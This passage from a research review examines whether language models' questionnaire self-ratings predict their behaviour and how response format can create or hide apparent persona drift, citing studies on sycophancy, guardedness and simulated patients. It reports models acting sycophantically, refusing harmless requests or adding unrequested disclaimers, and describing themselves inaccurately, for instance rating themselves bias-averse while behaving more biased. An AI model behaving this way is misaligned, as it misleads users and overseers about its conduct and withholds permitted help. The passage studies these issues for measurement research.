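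Persona prompts solve this problem by creating real differences. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and measured sycophancy, and told them to be self-controlled and measured risk-taking. They then tested how well self-ratings and behaviour each predicted whether a model had received the persona prompt. Across three wordings of the prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had received the agreeable persona by 37 to 81, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. Risk-taking did not predict whether a model had received the self-control persona.

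The personas consisted of words typical of the trait, and the BFI uses similar words, so a model could raise its rating just by repeating its instructions. The behavioural tests were also narrow, since an agreeable person may be warm and considerate without changing their mind about a moral dilemma.

Song and colleagues found a similar split with demographic personas. They told seven models to be, for example, male or over 80, and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. The table shows the cosine similarity between the two, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions:

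| Persona | PVQ-40 | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.60 | −0.03 |

Song and colleagues call the shifts in the replies incoherent, but for gender, politics and education, the similarities for the two personas in each pair are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. This would happen if both persona prompts moved a model's replies in the same direction, because men and women, for example, differ from the population average in roughly opposite directions. The personas may therefore have had a consistent effect on the replies that had little to do with who the persona was.

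The questionnaire shifts were mostly in the right direction, but relative to the spread of the values in each profile, they were more than three times as large as the real differences between groups. The models therefore exaggerated how much demographic groups differ.

According to Juan Manuel Contreras's summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts assigning a personality did change the text that models wrote afterwards, in the expected direction. Contreras also reports that they gave more than half a million Big Five items to 18 models, and that scores from the largest instruction-tuned models correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established human benchmarks.

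Zou and colleagues used the same way of prompting, with five adjectives such as "energetic" and the word "extremely". They made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o and had 500 people use one each. In 24 of 25 combinations of a trait and a task, users rated chatbots assigned a high level of the trait higher on it than chatbots assigned a low level. In a public-service task, for instance, chatbots assigned high agreeableness averaged 4.47 out of 5 for agreeableness, and those assigned low agreeableness averaged 2.07.

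These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues if a persona prompt mainly changes a model's tone. Users notice warmth or rudeness in every message, while the card task records only a number. Researchers therefore have some reason to expect an assigned personality to show in conversation, but less reason to expect it to change the model's decisions.

### Self-ratings and users' impressions

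A personality prompt can change both self-ratings and behaviour without the self-ratings being an accurate guide to the behaviour. Zou and colleagues had each chatbot fill in three Big Five questionnaires, which agreed well with each other, at an average correlation of 0.85. They then correlated the average of the three with the users' ratings:

| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning |
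|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Agreeableness | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Only agreeableness reached a moderate correlation, and it did so in every task. For extraversion, agreement was highest in the two tasks where the prompt made the most visible difference. In public service, users rated the highly extraverted chatbots 1.44 points above the introverted ones, but in guided learning the gap was only 0.30, perhaps because those conversations offer little opportunity to be outgoing.

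Two features of the design lower all these correlations. Each chatbot was assigned a level on only one trait, so for any given trait 80 of the 100 chatbots in a task had no assigned level. Each chatbot also had only one user, whose opinion is a noisy measure. If that opinion had a reliability of 0.5 and the self-ratings had no noise, the average correlation of 0.23 for conscientiousness would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.33, which is still weak.

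Zou and colleagues also asked users to rate the quality of the interaction. In travel planning, users' ratings of the chatbots' agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated with interaction quality at 0.71 and 0.76, while the chatbots' self-ratings on the same traits correlated with it at only 0.08 and 0.04. But the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the interaction, so a satisfied user would probably give higher scores for both. That would raise the correlations for the users' ratings but not for the self-ratings.

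### Comparing models with one another

A questionnaire that cannot predict how one model varies might still rank different models correctly. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested this with 25 models and four traits: empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They collected 260 statements from existing questionnaires, kept the 161 that an assistant could act on, and rewrote each as advice, such as telling someone who is upset with a person to try to see that person's side. They generated 16 dilemmas from each statement and had three reviewers check every dilemma, which reduced the set to 2,357. Ten people then chose the better action in each remaining dilemma.

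The models rated their agreement with the same statements from 1 to 7. For this comparison, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, since a model may follow a strong social norm on the others. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

This mismatch in level is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 4 on an agreement scale does not correspond to 50% of recommendations. In these dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people preferred the impulsive action, so a model that did so 55% of the time would be within the human range. The prompt also encouraged the models to commit to one option rather than give cautious answers that depend on the details. The order of the models is more informative, because models with higher self-ratings on a trait often did not show more of it in their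 advice.

Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude in their paper that self-reports cannot predict concrete behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) are more cautious in a blog post with the same title. They describe the results as evidence of "potential limitations" and say that settling the debate is beyond the scope of the work.

Human questionnaires may also cover the wrong traits for a language model. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about what chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, always in a fresh conversation. The answers formed five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups had very high internal consistency (α of at least 0.93) and did not match the Big Five.

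For behaviour, he collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user prompts. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three judge models rated them all. Across the 25 models, the correlations were:

| Construct | Self-ratings and human ratings | Human ratings and judge models |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
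| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the most informative result because human raters and judge models agreed most on how guarded the models were. This agreement indicates that the replies did differ in guardedness, but the self-ratings did not predict the differences. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

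Verbosity is a partial exception. Its observed correlation was 0.40, which Contreras estimates would be 0.71 if both measures were free of noise. But with only 25 models, the confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The study makes human personality terms a less likely cause of the gap, but the format of the items could still be responsible. Contreras also wrote scenario items with four response options. The models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on direct items about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). If two kinds of self-report disagree this much, neither can be a good guide to behaviour in general, though one could still be better than the other.

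### Ratings of one specific behaviour

Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict single acts, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that many earlier studies expected too much of the Big Five. Largely the same team wrote *The Personality Illusion*.

An alternative to Big Five items comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an act is a person's intention to do it. That intention depends on their attitude to the act, other people's expectations and their sense of control. Items based on this theory name the act and the situation, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a comparable Big Five item would describe someone who "is cautious". In people, intentions correlate with behaviour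 at about 0.47.

Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models such items about four tasks: the card game, sycophancy, honesty about their own confidence, and implicit bias, measured by the stereotyped associations a model makes between groups and words. Each task had two opposite versions of the items, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. The model answered the items and did the task in the same conversation in one condition, and in separate conversations with the same settings in the other.

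| Task | Rating and behaviour, same conversation | Rating and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one condition and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the correlation between self-ratings and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, close to the human figure. Including implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25. Correlations varied widely between tasks, and the one for the card game was no higher than that for broad traits in people. Models also differed greatly, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

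The Big Five predicted behaviour far less well under the same conditions. The best trait for each of the first three tasks correlated with behaviour at 0.06 or 0.07. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Part of this gap may come from the design, because the specific items came in two opposite versions, which would push the ratings apart, and the Big Five items did not.

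For implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal, and they count it as support for the theory. But anyone who took the ratings at face value would be more reassured by the models that behaved in a more biased way.

### Disposition or the words already in the conversation

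The agreement between self-ratings and behaviour within one conversation has two possible explanations. The model may have a stable tendency that shapes both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call common-cause coupling. Or the ratings may influence the behaviour because they are still in the context. A model that has just written that it intends to resist social pressure may resist it to stay consistent with what it wrote. The questionnaire items can also influence behaviour, because a question about a careful strategy suggests being careful.

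Separate conversations remove the second explanation, and the sycophancy result did not hold when they were used. The models' ratings were fairly similar in the two conditions (0.59), but their behaviour changed. In Qwen 235B, sycophancy in one condition correlated at −0.96 with sycophancy in the other, so its behaviour nearly reversed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. The model's overall agreement between ratings and behaviour fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

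Honesty is the best candidate for a real disposition, but Kocielnik and colleagues call the result provisional. The two versions of the honesty items were not exact opposites, so one of the checks could not be used. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation over all tasks in separate conversations.

Giving the models personas did not restore the agreement between self-ratings and behaviour. With 30 short character descriptions, the models' self-ratings became more stable between conversations in 75% of model and task combinations. However, their correlation with behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. This matches what Han and colleagues found with trait personas and implies that a persona's stable ratings are poor evidence that its behaviour will be stable.

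Measuring a model's self-ratings and behaviour in separate conversations is a stricter test than people usually face. Someone who tells a researcher that they intend to exercise more will remember saying so, which may be part of why human intentions predict behaviour. A model in a new conversation has no memory of its earlier answers. A fairer test might be whether a model acts on those answers when it can see them, as it can within a single long conversation.

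Sandhan and colleagues' method of replacing a model's earlier answers could help separate the two explanations. A researcher could let a model rate its intentions, replace the ratings with their opposites, and then give it the task. If its behaviour matches the reversed ratings, the model is responding to the text in its context. If its behaviour stays the same, something else is controlling it, which could still be the system prompt.

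A probe in a side copy falls between the two conditions, because the model never sees its ratings when it replies, but the ratings and the replies follow the same conversation. A user who praises caution for 20 turns may make both the ratings and the advice more cautious without any lasting change in the model. To measure the conversation's effect, a researcher can make two side copies at the same checkpoint, put the questionnaire in one and the behavioural task in the other, and repeat both after a neutral conversation of the same length.

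## How response format creates or hides apparent drift

A drift curve shows a persona's score at each checkpoint of a conversation. A constant format effect only moves the whole curve up or down, but an effect that changes during the conversation can look exactly like a change in the persona. The format can also hide a real change, for instance when ratings have already reached the end of the scale.

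### A rising curve from a stable trait

Suppose that a persona's extraversion stays at 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5 throughout a conversation, while its bias toward agreeing rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is the trait plus (1 − 2p) times the bias. Four questionnaires that differ only in their mix of items would then give these curves:

| Checkpoint | Bias | All forward-keyed | 3 of 8 reverse-keyed | 4 of 8 reverse-keyed | All reverse-keyed |
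|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.45 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 3.50 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.55 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.60 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Change | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.15 | 0 | −0.6 |

The balanced questionnaire correctly shows no drift, while the two one-sided ones show equal changes in opposite directions. Meyer and colleagues warn that a researcher can manufacture a model's profile by selecting items, and the table shows that selecting items can also manufacture a trend. Because Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, a researcher cannot assume that false drift will always appear as an increase in the trait.

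A changing bias can also hide real drift. If extraversion falls from 3.8 to 3.2 while the bias rises from 0.2 to 0.8, an all-forward questionnaire gives 4.0 at both checkpoints, but the balanced one shows the fall of 0.6.

Even a constant format effect can produce false drift if the researcher changes the format between checkpoints. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of a small model, Phi-3-mini, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The study used each order for half of its samples, a control that works when there are many samples per question.

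A researcher with one persona and eight items has far fewer answers to average. If a coin flip decides the order for each item at each checkpoint, an effect of this size would typically move the score by about 0.2 points from one checkpoint to the next. In an unlucky case, with two reversed items at one checkpoint and six at the next, the score would move by 0.4. Asking every item in both orders at every checkpoint prevents these shifts.

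### A flat curve from a changing persona

Now suppose that a model plays an extremely talkative student whose replies gradually get shorter. The second column shows the rating that the student would give if the scale continued past 5, and the last shows how talkative outside judges find the replies:

| Checkpoint | Rating without an upper limit | Actual self-rating | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
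| 1 | 6.5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 5 | 3.1 |

The self-ratings do not change while the observer ratings fall by 1.5 points. Balanced keying does not help, because the reverse-keyed items are stuck at 1 in the same way.

A researcher can restore some room for ratings to move by adding more extreme items. Token probabilities may also show a shift before the most probable answer changes. If the probability of a 5 falls from 0.98 to 0.80, with the remainder on 4 in both cases, the most probable answer is still 5, but the probability-weighted rating falls from 4.98 to 4.80.

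A flat self-rating in the middle of the scale needs another explanation, such as a model that restates its instructions.

### Simulated students with ADHD

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues compared self-reports with observer ratings in 3,952 conversations. Five models played students or employees with a high, moderate or low level of ADHD symptoms, or with no assigned level. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast.

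At turns 3, 6 and 9, the persona filled in a clinical ADHD questionnaire in a separate copy of the dialogue. Each time, three judge models that had not seen the persona's instructions filled in the observer version based on the latest three turns. Both versions give an index from 0 to 36.

In the unscripted conversations about school, Gemini 3.1 Pro played a friend who asked open questions about the persona's day. In the scripted ones, nine fixed prompts asked about lectures, group work and homework, with three turns for each. The workplace conversations followed the same pattern. The table shows the average change in the index from one checkpoint to the next, leaving out the personas with no assigned level:

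| Measure | School, unscripted | School, scripted | Work, unscripted | Work, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | +0.03 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.27 |
| Observer rating | −1.13 | −0.02 | −0.82 | −0.03 |

In the unscripted school conversations, the self-reports did not change significantly, while the observer ratings fell by 1.13 points per checkpoint, or about 2.3 points between turns 3 and 9. They fell by 4.0 points for the high-intensity personas and 2.8 for the moderate ones. Ratings of the low-intensity personas hardly changed, but they were already close to zero and had little room to fall. Scripted prompts almost removed the decline, which was only 0.1 points for the high-intensity personas.

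A ceiling effect could explain part of the flat self-reports. In separate runs with a single response, the high-intensity students rated themselves at 30.2 out of 36 on average. But the moderate-intensity students averaged 18.0, far from either end of the scale, and their self-reports fell by only 0.3 points in the unscripted conversations.

The moderate score is also hard to interpret because 18 is the exact midpoint of the index. Students with no assigned symptoms averaged 18.2 on the same questionnaire, while observers gave them only 4.4. A model that chooses middle options when it has no better information would score about 18 at every checkpoint, whatever its replies in the dialogue were like. The moderate students' flat curve is therefore weaker evidence of a stable persona than it appears.

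A growing bias toward agreement could also have hidden a decline. The index has 12 items, each worth up to 3 points. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues quote one item, "I avoid new challenges because I lack faith in my abilities", where agreement indicates more symptoms. If all 12 items work this way, a bias that grew by a third of a point per item would add 4 points, enough to hide the whole decline that observers saw in the high-intensity personas. Nothing indicates that this happened, but without reverse-keyed items the scores could not reveal it.

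### Fewer occasions to show the trait

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that a persona may have fewer chances to show its symptoms in later turns. The judges can rate only what appears in the latest three turns. If a conversation moves from a chaotic morning at school to weekend plans, there may be little inattention to rate, even though the persona would still forget its homework. The questionnaire, by contrast, includes direct questions about the symptoms each time.

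The scripted conversations are consistent with this explanation, since every segment contained a situation where symptoms could show and the decline almost disappeared. But the prompts also asked the persona to describe its "inner experience", which is close to asking for a self-report. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts can mechanically bring out the characteristics being measured. The results therefore show that the personas could still describe their symptoms at turn 9, but not that they would have shown them unprompted.

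*Persistent Personas* (2025) also found that personas faded faster in long task-focused dialogues than in dialogues about the persona itself. Task instructions may pull the model away from its character, as the study concludes, but a task may also give it fewer chances to show that character.

An earlier study by largely the same team as the school and workplace experiments found a similar gap. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, had seven models hold 1,370 conversations about a workday, with checkpoints at turns 6, 12 and 18:

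| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No assigned level | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.38 | 1.79 |

These conversations have twice as many reported turns as those in the later study, whose nine turns contain 18 messages. If the earlier study counted every message as a turn, the conversations in both studies are the same length.

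The judges in the earlier study also read all the turns so far instead of only the latest segment, so their ratings probably understate the decline. The observer ratings for the high-intensity personas were 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 at the three checkpoints. If the judges weighted all turns equally, the second segment alone would have scored 2 × 15.3 − 17.5 = 13.1, and the third 3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3 = 11.4. The drop from the first segment to the third would be 6.1 points instead of 3.5.

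Observer ratings also depend on how researchers collect them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the high-intensity personas an average of 19.0 in these conversations, while GPT 5.1 gave them 10.0. A researcher who switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT 5.1 between checkpoints could create an apparent decline of nine points. Agreement between the judges also fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 means identical ratings.

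### Simulated patients whose self-reports rose

Self-reports sometimes change over the course of a dialogue. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five models play patients from five published case reports. Each patient talked for nine exchanges with a scripted partner who showed interest but offered no opinions. After exchanges 3, 6 and 9, the model filled in the EDE-Q, a questionnaire that scores eating disorder symptoms from 0 to 6.

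The overall score rose significantly for four of the five models, by between 0.08 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) and 0.22 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For the fifth, GPT OSS 120B, it fell by 0.09, which was not significant. Most of the rise came from one part of the questionnaire. The second column below shows the range of average scores across the five cases when models gave a single response:

| Part of the questionnaire | Average scores | Change from exchange 3 to 9 |
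|---|---|---|
| Restraint (strict eating rules) | 3.4 to 5.4 | +0.21 to +0.74 |
| Shape Concern | 5.3 to 5.7 | +0.01 to +0.11 |
| Weight Concern | 5.2 to 5.7 | Not significant |

Shape and weight concern were already near the top of the scale, so they could hardly rise. The patients may really have described stricter eating rules as the conversation went on, but a growing tendency to choose high numbers would produce the same pattern, because it can raise only the scores that still have room. The questionnaire's fourth part, Eating Concern, which averaged between 4.5 and 5.3, could help separate the two explanations. A general tendency to choose high numbers should raise it too, while a change limited to eating rules should not.

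The observer ratings suggest that self-reports rose for different reasons in different models. When Gemini and DeepSeek played the patients, observer ratings rose along with the self-reports, so the conversations seem to have become more severe. When GPT 5.4 played them, observers rated each successive part of the conversation lower while the self-reports rose. With only the questionnaire, a researcher would have concluded that all three models were drifting in the same direction.

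The rise also moved the scores further from the real patients' scores. One woman with purging disorder had scored 2.64, but models playing her with the full case description gave average scores between 4.08 and 5.37 even in single responses, so answers that stay near the ceiling can be consistently wrong.

The ADHD and eating disorder results are easier to reconcile when expressed as shares of the scale. Eating disorder scores rose by 1.3% to 3.7% of the range. ADHD self-reports also rose slightly but significantly in the scripted conversations, by about 0.8% of the range in the school setting and 1.5% at work, but did not change significantly in the unscripted ones. A conversation that keeps returning to a condition may make the persona report more of it. The persona's descriptions of its symptoms build up in the context, and the model may draw on them when it answers the questionnaire.

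### Fourteen questionnaires and 36 themes

An earlier study tracked many more traits through a conversation. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested nine models. Two copies of a model answered 36 questions about life, values and feelings, taken from a psychological study of how strangers become close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the researchers gave the model 14 questionnaires with 40 subscales in total, ten times each. They then tested whether the scores differed between the three points.

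The table shows how many of the 40 subscales did not change significantly when the models had no assigned persona:

| Model | Subscales without significant change |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. They attribute this to larger models inventing details about their lives and then treating these as facts about themselves, while small models more often answered as an AI and had fewer such details to build on. Assigning a persona did not reliably reduce drift. Depending on the type of persona, GPT-4o kept two or six subscales stable, and Llama 3.1 405B kept 16 or 10.

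Response format could explain part of the difference between small and large models. A model that gives the same number for every item would pass all 40 tests without having a stable character. Meyer and colleagues found five models that did this, four of which had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Choi and colleagues tested different models, but these results show why a lack of significant change can mean that a model gives the same answer whatever the question is. Noisy answers can also keep a real change from reaching significance.

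The study had no checkpoint before the conversation, so it could not detect a change during the first 12 themes. A model that drifted a long way in that period and little afterward could still have counted as stable.

### Response bias at successive checkpoints

No published study appears to have measured response bias at successive checkpoints of a conversation. Meyer and colleagues measured each model's bias only once, outside any conversation. The ADHD and eating disorder studies tracked total scores, which combine the trait and the bias. Sandhan and colleagues noted in 2025 that most personality tests of language models did not account for the preceding conversation.

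The closest evidence concerns yes/no judgements. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models make judgements such as whether a piece of code was ready for use or whether a comment was appropriate. Each model judged the same items with no history and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements. The answers in these histories were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

The dialogue history changed the probability of answering "no" by about five percentage points on average. Items a model had already been uncertain about shifted about twice as much as the others. The effect was no larger after 50 turns than after five.

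About 7% of the replies could not be read as "yes" or "no", and if all of them had gone against the effect, it would have nearly disappeared. The direction of the effect also needs checking, because Temkit defines a positive score as a shift toward the answers in the history, but the paper describes a negative average score as a shift toward them.

If questionnaire answers behave the same way, the bias would change early in the conversation and then stay level. The curve would jump between a baseline taken beforehand and the first checkpoint, and a study without that baseline would miss the jump. In ordinary conversations, however, the mix of answers is not fixed at 90%, so a user who gets the model to agree more and more often could still produce a gradually growing bias.

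### A procedure for separating format from drift

No single questionnaire can rule out all these effects, but a researcher can combine several measurements at each checkpoint.

1. **Balance the items.** Use equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for each trait, and drop any that the model misreads. Test the questionnaire on the persona before the study, and replace items that already receive the highest or lowest rating. Keep the wording and the set of items identical at every checkpoint.
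2. **Ask each item in both option orders.** Put every version in its own side copy, so that one answer cannot influence the next. Start with a checkpoint before the first message.
3. **Add a second format.** Open questions show whether the change also appears when the model has no options to choose from. Pairs of equally desirable statements are an alternative if flattering answers are the main concern.
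4. **Measure behaviour on the same turns.** Have the same judges rate the replies since the previous checkpoint. In separate side copies, also give the persona a few fixed situations in which the trait can show, such as a stranger starting a conversation on a train.
5. **Run a comparison conversation.** Repeat all the measurements in a neutral conversation of the same length, and repeat both conversations several times.
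6. **Report the parts separately.** For each checkpoint, give the balanced trait score, the estimated bias, half the difference between the two option orders, the share of usable answers, the second-format score and both behavioural scores. Include the spread across repeated conversations.

The fixed situations in step 4 give the persona chances to show the trait even when the main conversation offers few, without steering that conversation. If observer ratings of the conversation fall but the persona behaves as before in the fixed situations, the conversation probably gave it fewer chances to show the trait. If observer ratings fall and the trait also weakens in the fixed situations, while the self-ratings stay flat, the questionnaire is probably missing a change. Each situation should describe an event and let the persona respond, because a question about its inner experience would produce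 another self-report.

Consistent questionnaire answers cannot replace the behavioural measure. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, the models' Big Five ratings hardly predicted their behaviour, although under persona prompts the ratings were as internally consistent as people's (average α between 0.79 and 0.86).

An average score can change between checkpoints because different conversations produced usable answers, even if the model's answers have not drifted. In the *Stable Personas* study, Grok 4.1 with no assigned symptoms averaged 16.6, 18.5 and 16.5 on the self-report at the three checkpoints, based on 8, 6 and 14 usable questionnaires. The rise at the second checkpoint may therefore come from the particular conversations that produced usable answers.

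### The number of model calls

Consider a study of two traits, each with four forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items. It also has four open questions and four fixed situations, and three models serve as judges. One checkpoint needs the following calls:

| Measurement | Calls to the persona's model | Calls to judge models |
|---|---|---|
| 16 items in two option orders | 32 | 0 |
| 4 open questions, each coded by one judge | 4 | 4 |
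| 4 fixed situations, each rated by three judges | 4 | 12 |
| Replies since the previous checkpoint, rated by three judges | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

At 59 calls per checkpoint, the four checkpoints (before the conversation and after turns 6, 12 and 18) take 236 calls. Three of these aren't needed because there are no replies to rate before the conversation starts, which leaves 233. If each turn consists of a message and a reply, both written by models, the conversation adds 36 calls, for a total of 269. The neutral comparison doubles this to 538, and 20 repetitions bring the study to 10,760 calls.

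Putting all 16 items into one prompt would reduce the questionnaire from 32 calls per checkpoint to two, and the whole study to 5,960 calls. The answers could then influence each other, and they might be more flattering. Dropping the second option order would save only 16 calls per checkpoint, or 2,560 in the whole study, but the researcher could no longer tell how much of each score came from the order of the options.
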